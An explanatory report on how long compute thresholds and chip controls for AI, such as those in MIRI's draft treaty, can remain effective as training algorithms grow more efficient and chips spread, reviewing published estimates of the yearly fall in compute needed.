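# How long compute limits on AI can last as algorithms improve and chips spread

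## What are compute limits on AI, and what could make them fail?

Compute limits are rules that restrain AI development by controlling the computation it needs. Some cap the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Others govern who may buy, own, rent or make the specialised chips that carry out those operations. Mild versions are already law in some places, mostly to decide which companies have to report to a regulator. The strictest versions are only proposals, meant to stop anyone from building an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe.

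One of the most detailed of the strict proposals is a draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs and puts nearly all AI chips under inspection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. The draft is a useful test case even for readers who don't share that view, because it sets numerical limits that can be compared with what chips and training methods can do.

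### What training compute is

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, together with a scheme for combining them with an input. To train it, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one). For each token the computer first runs the model forward to get a prediction. That takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backward to find how far each parameter contributed to the error, so as to nudge it in the right direction, and that takes about four more. Hence the usual approximation:

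training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The model routes each token through a few of its many parts, so only 49 billion parameters are active for any one token, and only those add to the arithmetic. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the active parameters and the tokens (6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion) gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a slight underestimate, because it leaves out the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text to one another and all the training after the first stage. The European Commission appears to count in much the same way. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model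 thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes an official example with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the same formula.

Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran, and the fraction of full speed they sustained in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. This total is easy to confuse with the chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP per second to how fast it goes. Slow chips can therefore reach any total if they run for long enough.

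### Why regulators count operations

Governments would ideally limit what a model can do, but MIRI's team explains in a post on its choice of thresholds that nobody knows this until the model has been trained, and by then it may be too late. Compute can be known earlier, because a developer has to settle the size of the model and the amount of data, and find the chips, before the run begins. More compute also tends to produce a better model. Researchers have measured regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and the size of a model's prediction errors.

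A company that rents out computing power could also confirm how much a customer used without seeing any trade secrets, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre. The study adds that using more compute costs more, so a rule based on compute applies to the richest developers and exempts most university groups and small firms.

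Software can be copied freely, but AI chips are expensive physical objects with very few makers. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the part that does the arithmetic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists further bottlenecks. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues concede that China has an emerging supply chain, but inspectors would still have only a modest number of factories to watch.

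These advantages depend on circumstances. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three that make control through compute more effective: a given capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and using a lot of compute requires a large data centre.

Compute is also only a rough stand-in for capability. Prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, but practical skills can improve suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 were almost useless at arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, where their scores rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. Developers now also do a good deal to improve models after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these later improvements, such as further training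 on selected examples, can help as much as multiplying the original compute by 5 to 20, usually for around 1 percent of the original cost. Erben and colleagues accept that developments like these have weakened the link between compute and capability, but they still consider compute the best measure available before a model is in use.

### Four kinds of limit

How much this roughness matters depends on what happens when a developer exceeds the limit. The mildest kind of limit is a threshold that triggers scrutiny, as in the European Union's AI Act, where developers of models above 10^25 FLOP have to notify the Commission and assess the risks. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter, and argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork and run a few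 tests.

A threshold for a ban has no second stage to correct it, so where it is set matters far more. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements and find prohibitions at 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. By the count above, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be at nearly ten times the lowest limit and just under the next. The range reflects ignorance as much as differing tolerance for risk. MIRI's team writes that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and calls its own figure a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build one with the methods available when the treaty begins.

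The two kinds of threshold also need to track different things. A regulator that wants to examine the leading models can raise its threshold as those models use more compute. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds this way, to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models. They advise against using them to track a fixed level of capability, which gets harder every year as methods improve. But a ban meant to keep anyone from developing a certain capability has to track a fixed level.

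The third kind of limit applies to machines. Nobody can see a training run from outside a building, so a ban on runs needs some control over the places where they could happen. The MIRI draft therefore caps the computing power that anyone may keep outside monitored sites at 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, or 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares that amount of computing power to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

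The last kind of limit is chip controls in the narrower sense, which are rules on who may acquire chips or the equipment to make them. The United States already restricts exports of both, chiefly to slow particular rivals, but such rules don't limit what permitted buyers do. In the MIRI draft, chip controls support the other limits by keeping hardware away from countries outside the treaty. Even members would need special consent to buy chipmaking equipment, because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can keep making chips long after its owner has left the agreement.

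| What the MIRI draft covers | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between the monitoring line and the bans | Above 10^22 FLOP | Developer reports code and data beforehand; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Small training runs | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
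| Chips in one place or one network | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members | Any quantity | Presumption of refusal |

Scher and colleagues chose the chip cap with the training limits in mind. They calculate that 16 H100s running at a realistic but optimistic pace would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the monitoring threshold, and two years to perform 10^24, the prohibition threshold. A small group with permitted hardware could therefore easily reach the first threshold, but would have to run its chips for an unusually long time to reach the second.

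### Two ways to fail

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, sets out two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and any model that developers can train below the threshold must be harmless. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A limit on training has to work before the first such model exists, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

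Suppose, as a made-up example, that the first dangerous model needs 10^25 FLOP with existing methods. That run would use ten times the compute the MIRI draft allows, and 16 H100s would take twenty years to finish it. If better methods cut the requirement to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a company could legally train the model in a monitored data centre if it got permission, and a group with 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in a year. If the requirement fell to 10^22 FLOP, the group would need a week and would not have to tell anyone.

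In the first kind of failure, it becomes possible to train a dangerous model below the legal limit, even if nobody cheats. The draft offers some protection, because inspectors watch every run above 10^22 and the treaty's technical body can halt one that begins to look worrying, but they would have to recognise the danger before the training ended. This failure is driven by improving algorithmic efficiency, which here includes better data, so the draft also bans research into better methods. Developers can also hasten it deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four techniques, collected by Pistillo and Villalobos, for getting top-level performance while staying under a threshold: training a smaller model further, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model that someone has already trained, and using more computation when the model runs, which adds nothing to training compute.

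Cheaper chips do not contribute to this first failure, because a run of 10^24 FLOP is the same number of operations on any chip, at any price.

In the second kind of failure, it becomes possible to train a dangerous model on machines that nobody monitors. Some of these machines are permitted under the cap. Others are hidden, and those may matter more. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100. Under their assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about twelve days, while the 16 permitted under the cap would take two years.

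Algorithmic efficiency also drives this failure, because smaller machines are enough when algorithms need less computing power. As price-performance (the computing speed that a dollar buys) improves, more people can afford a cluster that matters, and such a cluster takes up less room. MIRI's *Summary* puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a cap of 16 H100-equivalents now equals about 50 to 160 ordinary machines. If home computers become fast enough, a cap fixed at that level will start to catch hobbyists, and raising it to spare them would leave more computing power unmonitored.

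Barnett adds that the limits could fail even without new chips. If developers learn to train one model across many separate sites over ordinary connections, each site could stay under the cap while the sites together do a prohibited amount of computation.

The spread of chip manufacturing matters because inspectors start tracking new chips at the factory. While a handful of plants make nearly all new chips, inspectors can follow each one from the plant to a declared data centre. A country that learns to make its own chips and stays outside the treaty can supply any number of unmonitored machines, and refusing to sell it chips then has little effect. Barnett judges that new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, as long as the industry stays concentrated.

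The two failures also have different remedies. Governments can respond to the first by lowering the legal limit, which on paper means changing a number. To address the second, they have to find and watch more and smaller machines, which becomes increasingly expensive and intrusive. But lowering the limit soon creates the second problem too. If the treaty's members moved the ban from 10^24 down to 10^22, someone could break it with a week's work on 16 permitted chips, out of sight of any inspector, so the chip cap would have to come down as well. Scher and colleagues allow for a cut to 8 H100-equivalents, but they expect that enforcing even the cap of 16 would be hard.

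## How fast is the compute needed for a fixed capability falling?

A government that has to keep lowering a compute limit needs to know how quickly training methods improve. For language models, most central estimates put the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability between about 3× and 20×. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 FLOP in about two years at 3× a year, or in about nine months at 20×.

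Individual estimates are uncertain by more than they differ from one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collected the published figures in a 2026 newsletter essay and found error bars ranging from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

### Two ways of measuring

The more direct way to measure this is to pick a test score and track the least training compute any model has used to reach it. Developers keep lowering that record, and a line through the successive records on a logarithmic scale gives a yearly rate. If the first model to reach the score took 10^25 FLOP and a model released a year later took 10^24, the rate is a 10× reduction per year.

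Each trend line is usually fitted to only a few models, though, so one unusual model can distort it badly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. It is more likely that Grok 4 was trained with more compute than necessary.

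The other way is to fit an equation to many models at once. The equation relates a model's performance to its training compute and release date, and any improvement that compute doesn't explain is attributed to better methods. This uses far more data, but the answer depends on the form of the equation. The effects of compute and methods are also hard to separate because both have improved together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5× a year.

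Neither approach separates the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. Both also depend on compute figures, many of which researchers have to estimate because companies often keep them secret.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat something a model has already done. Frontier progress is the gain that better methods give a developer trying to do something no model has done. Researchers can calculate catch-up progress from release dates, scores and compute estimates. To measure frontier progress, they need to know how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Nobody runs that experiment at full size, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models built with the old methods.

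Catch-up is probably the faster of the two in general. A follower can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model. The follower also knows the goal is reachable, and often roughly how to reach it. But progress at the frontier could be faster if extra compute brings less and less improvement there, because even a modest improvement in methods could then match the gain from an enormous increase in compute.

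Distillation is also limited by what existing models can do. Epoch AI notes in its essay that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't make new ones possible at 10^25. So a ban that takes effect before anyone has built a dangerous model, as MIRI intends, mostly has to withstand frontier progress. Once someone has built one, the catch-up rate applies. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would face some of both, because the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 already, and other developers could catch up to everything those models can do.

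Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the best models, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold at the top. Efficiency mattered far more below the frontier. The least compute any major developer used to score 15 percent (after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold. When small developers are included, with the same test, threshold and period, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Some model had passed that score by January 2023, so these falls took at most 26 months, which implies rates of at least 6× a year for major developers and 60× a year for all developers.

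### Early estimates

Hernandez and Brown made the first careful measurement, for image classifiers, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They trained designs that came after AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, and counted the operations each took to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.7 a year.

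Hernandez and Brown ran the training themselves, so they didn't have to guess how much compute others had used. Their result is still sensitive to small choices. AlexNet barely improved in the last third of its training, and if its makers had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI then made a statistical estimate from a dataset of about a hundred vision models. They found that the compute requirement halved every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. They also calculated that, in the fixed-score method, the choice of score alone can change the estimate about tenfold. Old methods need only a little more compute than new ones to reach an easy score but might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, so the improvement looks much larger when the score is hard. If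 the same holds for language models, it is a problem for compute limits, because the capabilities that governments worry about are the hard ones.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, brought the statistical method to text. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, along with their scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. Their starting point was a known scaling law, which in simplified form is:

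prediction error = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to fit. Ho and colleagues then let N and D grow exponentially over time, as though each year's better methods made every model slightly larger and gave it slightly more data. Since training compute is proportional to N times D, adding the two growth rates gives the yearly gain in compute efficiency. They tried about 90 versions of the equation. In their preferred version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a 2.7× efficiency gain per year.

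The published version, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), keeps the central figure of about eight months but widens the interval to roughly 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year, and labels it a 90 percent interval. Epoch AI's essay labels the same range a 95 percent interval and attributes it to updated data. The old interval is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which many governments read, attributes a rate of roughly 2× to 6× a year to a 2024 study, and this range matches the preprint's narrower interval.

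The trend also may not compound as neatly as the equation assumes. From 2014 to 2023 it would add up to a 22,000-fold reduction in compute, but Ho and colleagues saw no reduction as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

### Estimates from newer models

All of this concerned how well models predict text, before developers began putting much effort into later stages of training. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues looked at what models can do. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability, and then used the equation

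capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at families of models that one company had trained in the same way at several sizes. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6. Methods therefore cut the compute requirement about 6× a year.

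The result depends almost entirely on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives 4× a year, while using the Llama 3.1 models gives 20×, and Ho and colleagues don't know why the two differ. Their full range is 1× to 50×. When they estimated k from all models instead of model families, they got about 3× a year, and when they fitted k and the yearly gain together, they got 20×. The fixed-score method gave results from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×.

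Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used another measure of capability, the time horizon tracked by the evaluation group METR. This is the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI models complete half the time. Up to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. From two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that doubling the training compute, with methods unchanged, lengthens the horizon by about 37 percent. At that rate, doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute, so doubling it every seven months through compute alone would require compute to grow about 14× a year. Training compute actually grew about 4× a year, which leaves roughly 3.5× a year for better methods. Whitfill and colleagues give an interval equivalent to 1.9× to 37× and advise caution, because they estimated the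 effect of compute from only two families.

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, first author on the draft treaty. Scher took Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten tests. For every fifth point on the index, he drew a line through the models that reached it with the least compute. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16× a year. Giving more weight to the lines he trusted more, he got an average of almost 60× a year. Individual lines ranged from 2× to 30,000×. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated catch-up progress at 20× a year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 200×.

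Scher checked the trend against two of Alibaba's models. About seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B's release, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall about 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, using so many more tokens that it costs more to run than the larger model.

Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10× a year when all training compute is counted, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×. Its author, who co-wrote several of the studies above, admits that his estimate could easily change. Quite different methods all give rates of several-fold a year, which is part of the case for the estimate. Individual comparisons also give such rates. For example, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on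 MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, which implies a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

| Source | What it measured | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (Epoch AI) | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
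| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined scale from 38 tests | 6× | 1× to 50× (across model families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× (95%) |
| Scher (MIRI) | Index of ten tests, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60×; overall guess 20× | 2× to 200× (80%, for the guess) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from all of the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

People who rely on these estimates use very different figures. Barnett cites a range of 3× to 60× a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into one of about 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. However, the main estimate of the four measures the compute needed to run a model, which can fall at a different rate.

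### Outliers and training to the test

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, challenged Scher's estimate in a public exchange. Shah argued that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Many people think their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods. If so, the next model to match them would look like a large gain in efficiency. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his original claim was wrong, but noted that removing just two models had changed the average a lot. He thought the median was more trustworthy.

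Shah also thought the enormous spread between the lines showed that the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular number from it, but replied that even the lower results were mostly above the 3× a year he had believed before. Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress, but still thought Scher's method overstated the rate.

One of Shah's reasons was that developers have become more likely to train their models for the tests, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Another was that newer models reason at length, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Scher regards reasoning as a real improvement in methods, like any other. Scher's accounting seems right for a limit on training compute, because the limit doesn't apply to the compute a model uses later. But it counts compute that has only moved from training to use as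 part of the saving.

The evidence on training to the test is mixed. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues compared results on tests that AI companies advertise with results on tests that they don't. Models were two or three months of progress ahead on the advertised tests, which could be chance. That gap is too small to explain away a trend of several-fold a year.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues give more reason for doubt in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They took about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026 and estimated the best score that developers could reach on each of six tests with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of the tests, estimates from earlier models held up well for later ones. The reachable score clearly kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. If methods were improving tenfold a year at everything,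 the old estimates should have failed on more of the tests, unless models were already scoring close to the maximum. Perhaps the fastest gains come where developers concentrate their effort, in which case how fast the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls would depend partly on whether anyone is working towards it.

### Unequal labs and missing data

Whitfill raised a different problem with the statistical studies. The equation in Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper treats all developers as having equally good methods at any one time, which is plainly false. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, for instance, the equation attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods. The error can go in either direction. Epoch AI's essay calls the objection potentially devastating and concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times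 slower than the paper's estimate.

Mertens and colleagues partly answer this by giving each major developer its own level of efficiency in their equation. They estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did. Within a single company, after allowing for release date, models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. With the differences between developers removed, the estimated shared improvement in these data was still 7.5-fold over the period. The midpoints of the first and last groups of models are about twenty months apart, so this is roughly 3.5× a year. The figure excludes whatever individual companies discovered and kept to themselves.

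Post-training, the work developers do after a model has learned to predict text, is harder to account for. It includes the reinforcement learning (practice on problems with rewards for right answers) that produces reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's essay, none of the estimates fully captures improvements in post-training, because companies publish so little about how much compute it takes. Test scores reflect the benefits of post-training, but the compute estimates mostly omit the compute it used, so newer models seem to have needed less than they did. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models he used, though not for Grok 4. An estimate based on pretraining alone underestimates progress instead, because it leaves out the gains from post-training. Epoch AI lists a separate analysis in which early reasoning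 models improved on science and maths tests by as much as they would have with about ten times more compute. The 2024 study of text prediction would miss all of that improvement.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah also made testable forecasts. Their reference point was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year later the least training compute needed to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold fall. Shah, taking Scher's data at face value, predicted 3 × 10^23, a fall of about thirteenfold. Their 80 percent ranges were wide, reaching 1.9 × 10^24 for Scher and 10^24 for Shah at the upper end.

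Nobody can score these forecasts as written, because the index changed soon afterwards. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 dropped three of the old tests. The best models scored 73 on the previous version and 50 on the new one, according to the news site The Decoder. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests again in June, and when it released a further update in August, the leading model had 63 points. Seven weeks before the deadline, no model had reached 65 on the new scale with any amount of compute.

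A rough check is still possible if we assume that scores shrank in proportion, which would make 65 on the old scale about 45 on version 4.0. At the end of July, Artificial Analysis gave an updated DeepSeek V4 Flash 50 points, six more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro had, so the update very probably clears the old mark. It has the same architecture as April's V4 Flash. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from the coding-model start-up Magic, puts the April model's pretraining at 2.55 × 10^24 FLOP. That is only a third less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used, and above both forecasters' ranges.

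But V4 Flash may not be the qualifying model that took the least compute to train. In August, Alibaba's much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 (Willison 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Its training compute isn't public. If all 27 billion parameters are active, training it on about 1.9 trillion tokens would match Shah's forecast, and 1.2 trillion would match Scher's. DeepSeek used more than 30 trillion for each of its V4 models. With that much data, the Qwen model would have taken about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, despite its small size.

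The models with known training compute are weak evidence that the requirement is falling more slowly than either man expected. An even smaller model may have passed the old mark by September without its developer disclosing how much compute was used to train it.

### Magic's fiftyfold saving

The most striking recent claim about efficiency is in an update Magic published on 8 September 2026. The company trained a base model (one with no post-training) with 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP, for about $500,000. It compared this model with the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 61 times as much.

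The comparison used pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Magic reports it in bits per byte of text, and lower is better. The two models tied at 0.202 on private computer code. DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead on recent research papers, at 0.404 against 0.407, and Magic's was ahead on worked solutions to maths problems, at 0.647 against 0.678. Magic also drew a curve through its own models of different sizes to find where each rival's loss would fall on it. By that method, its recipe is 48 times more efficient than DeepSeek's on code, 45 times on research papers and 127 times on maths solutions.

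These multiples depend heavily on the kind of text. Among research papers, the saving over DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranged from 21-fold in mathematics to 120-fold in computer science. Magic wants to automate coding and AI research, and says it gives lower priority to subjects such as local news and sport. A company with different priorities would presumably see the savings on other kinds of text.

Lower loss was also a poor guide to solving problems. Magic gave its model a short run of reinforcement learning on mathematics, then tested it on 400 private competition problems. The model solved 31 percent, against 65 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though it had been slightly better at predicting maths solutions. This doesn't prove that the base model was worse. Magic presumes that its rivals used orders of magnitude more compute on reinforcement learning, and with equal post-training the gap might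 shrink or disappear. But nobody has shown that a model of this size can match DeepSeek-V4-Pro at mathematics.

Magic's next larger model, pretrained with 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP and given the same kind of short reinforcement learning, solved 72 percent. That is more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved with about six times as much pretraining compute. The demonstrated saving on this test is therefore about sixfold, though the loss figures hint at a much larger one.

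Neither number is a yearly rate. DeepSeek's V4 generation was only about five months old at the time, and most of the gap probably reflects the kind of differences in method between companies that Mertens and colleagues measured. Magic's record of its own progress is closer to a yearly rate. The company reports a 505-fold gain in efficiency between its second-generation recipe, in late 2024, and its fifth, in September 2026, which is about 30× a year. Some of that gain came from fixing bugs, because the company's early attempts at larger runs kept failing.

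Under the MIRI draft, a company could legally train the smaller of Magic's two models with the inspectors' approval. At the pace the draft assumes, 16 unmonitored H100s would perform the same number of operations in just under four months. Training the larger model, which beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro at mathematics, would take 63 percent more compute than the draft allows, and the same 16 chips would need more than three years to train it.

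## Where do the efficiency gains come from, and do they have a limit?

At 10× a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall a million-fold in six years. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, almost six years before DeepSeek-V3 came out at the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI's essay, the two models probably don't differ enough to explain such a large factor. Both are Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, though DeepSeek's engineers improved many of its parts. So either the 10× rate is too high, or most of the gain came from something other than new algorithms.

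The source of an efficiency gain matters for compute limits because anyone with a few chips can use some gains, while others appear only in large training runs or depend on a stronger model that someone else has trained.

### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Most estimates treat a better method as saving the same proportion of compute at any scale, so a change that halves the compute for a small training run also halves it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for 2012 to 2023.

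One set of experiments started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual parts for older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same pretraining loss. The savings from the newer parts were modest, each less than a factor of 4. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters after each batch of text) reduced it by a factor of 1.87.

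Testing inventions one at a time also exaggerates what they contributed. When the researchers reverted four parts at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the four separate effects predicts 3.43 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare reverting a single part to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T.

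Gundlach and colleagues found the large gain when they compared whole designs at several sizes. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A Transformer instead compares the tokens in a passage directly with one another. The researchers trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of broadly similar size, on the same web text. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

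The Transformer is thus a scale-dependent improvement, a change whose saving grows with the training run. Gundlach and colleagues describe each design with the equation

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

where C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α sets how quickly extra compute helps. They found 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With those exponents, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. (The two measured points show it growing somewhat faster than that.)

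Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent change, which corrected a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team used a model called Chinchilla to show that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the old advice did little harm in small training runs but wasted nearly nine tenths of the compute in the largest ones.

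When they extend these results to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they take as the 2025 frontier, the total gain over the LSTM is 21,400-fold. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction for almost 10, which leaves only about 2.5 for everything else they counted. Their total for 2012 to 2023 is 6,930-fold, or 2.2× a year.

On this account, part of what earlier studies measured as yearly progress in methods came from using old methods in bigger training runs. Suppose developers train the same kind of Transformer with more compute every year and invent nothing. Their efficiency would rise 63 percent a year measured against an LSTM, but not at all measured against a plain Transformer. Epoch AI's essay, whose author led the 2024 study, largely accepts this criticism. It adds that models improved over the latest year without much growth in training compute, which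 better data would explain more easily than scale dependence would.

### What small developers gain

If savings grow with scale, developers with little compute have gained less than the headline rates suggest. For a fixed 10^18 FLOP, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 155-fold, or 1.9× a year, compared with headline figures of 21,400-fold and 3.5× a year. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer. Reinforcement learning may also work better at large scale, because a model has to solve some problems by luck before it can learn from rewards, though Forethought calls the evidence for this inconclusive.

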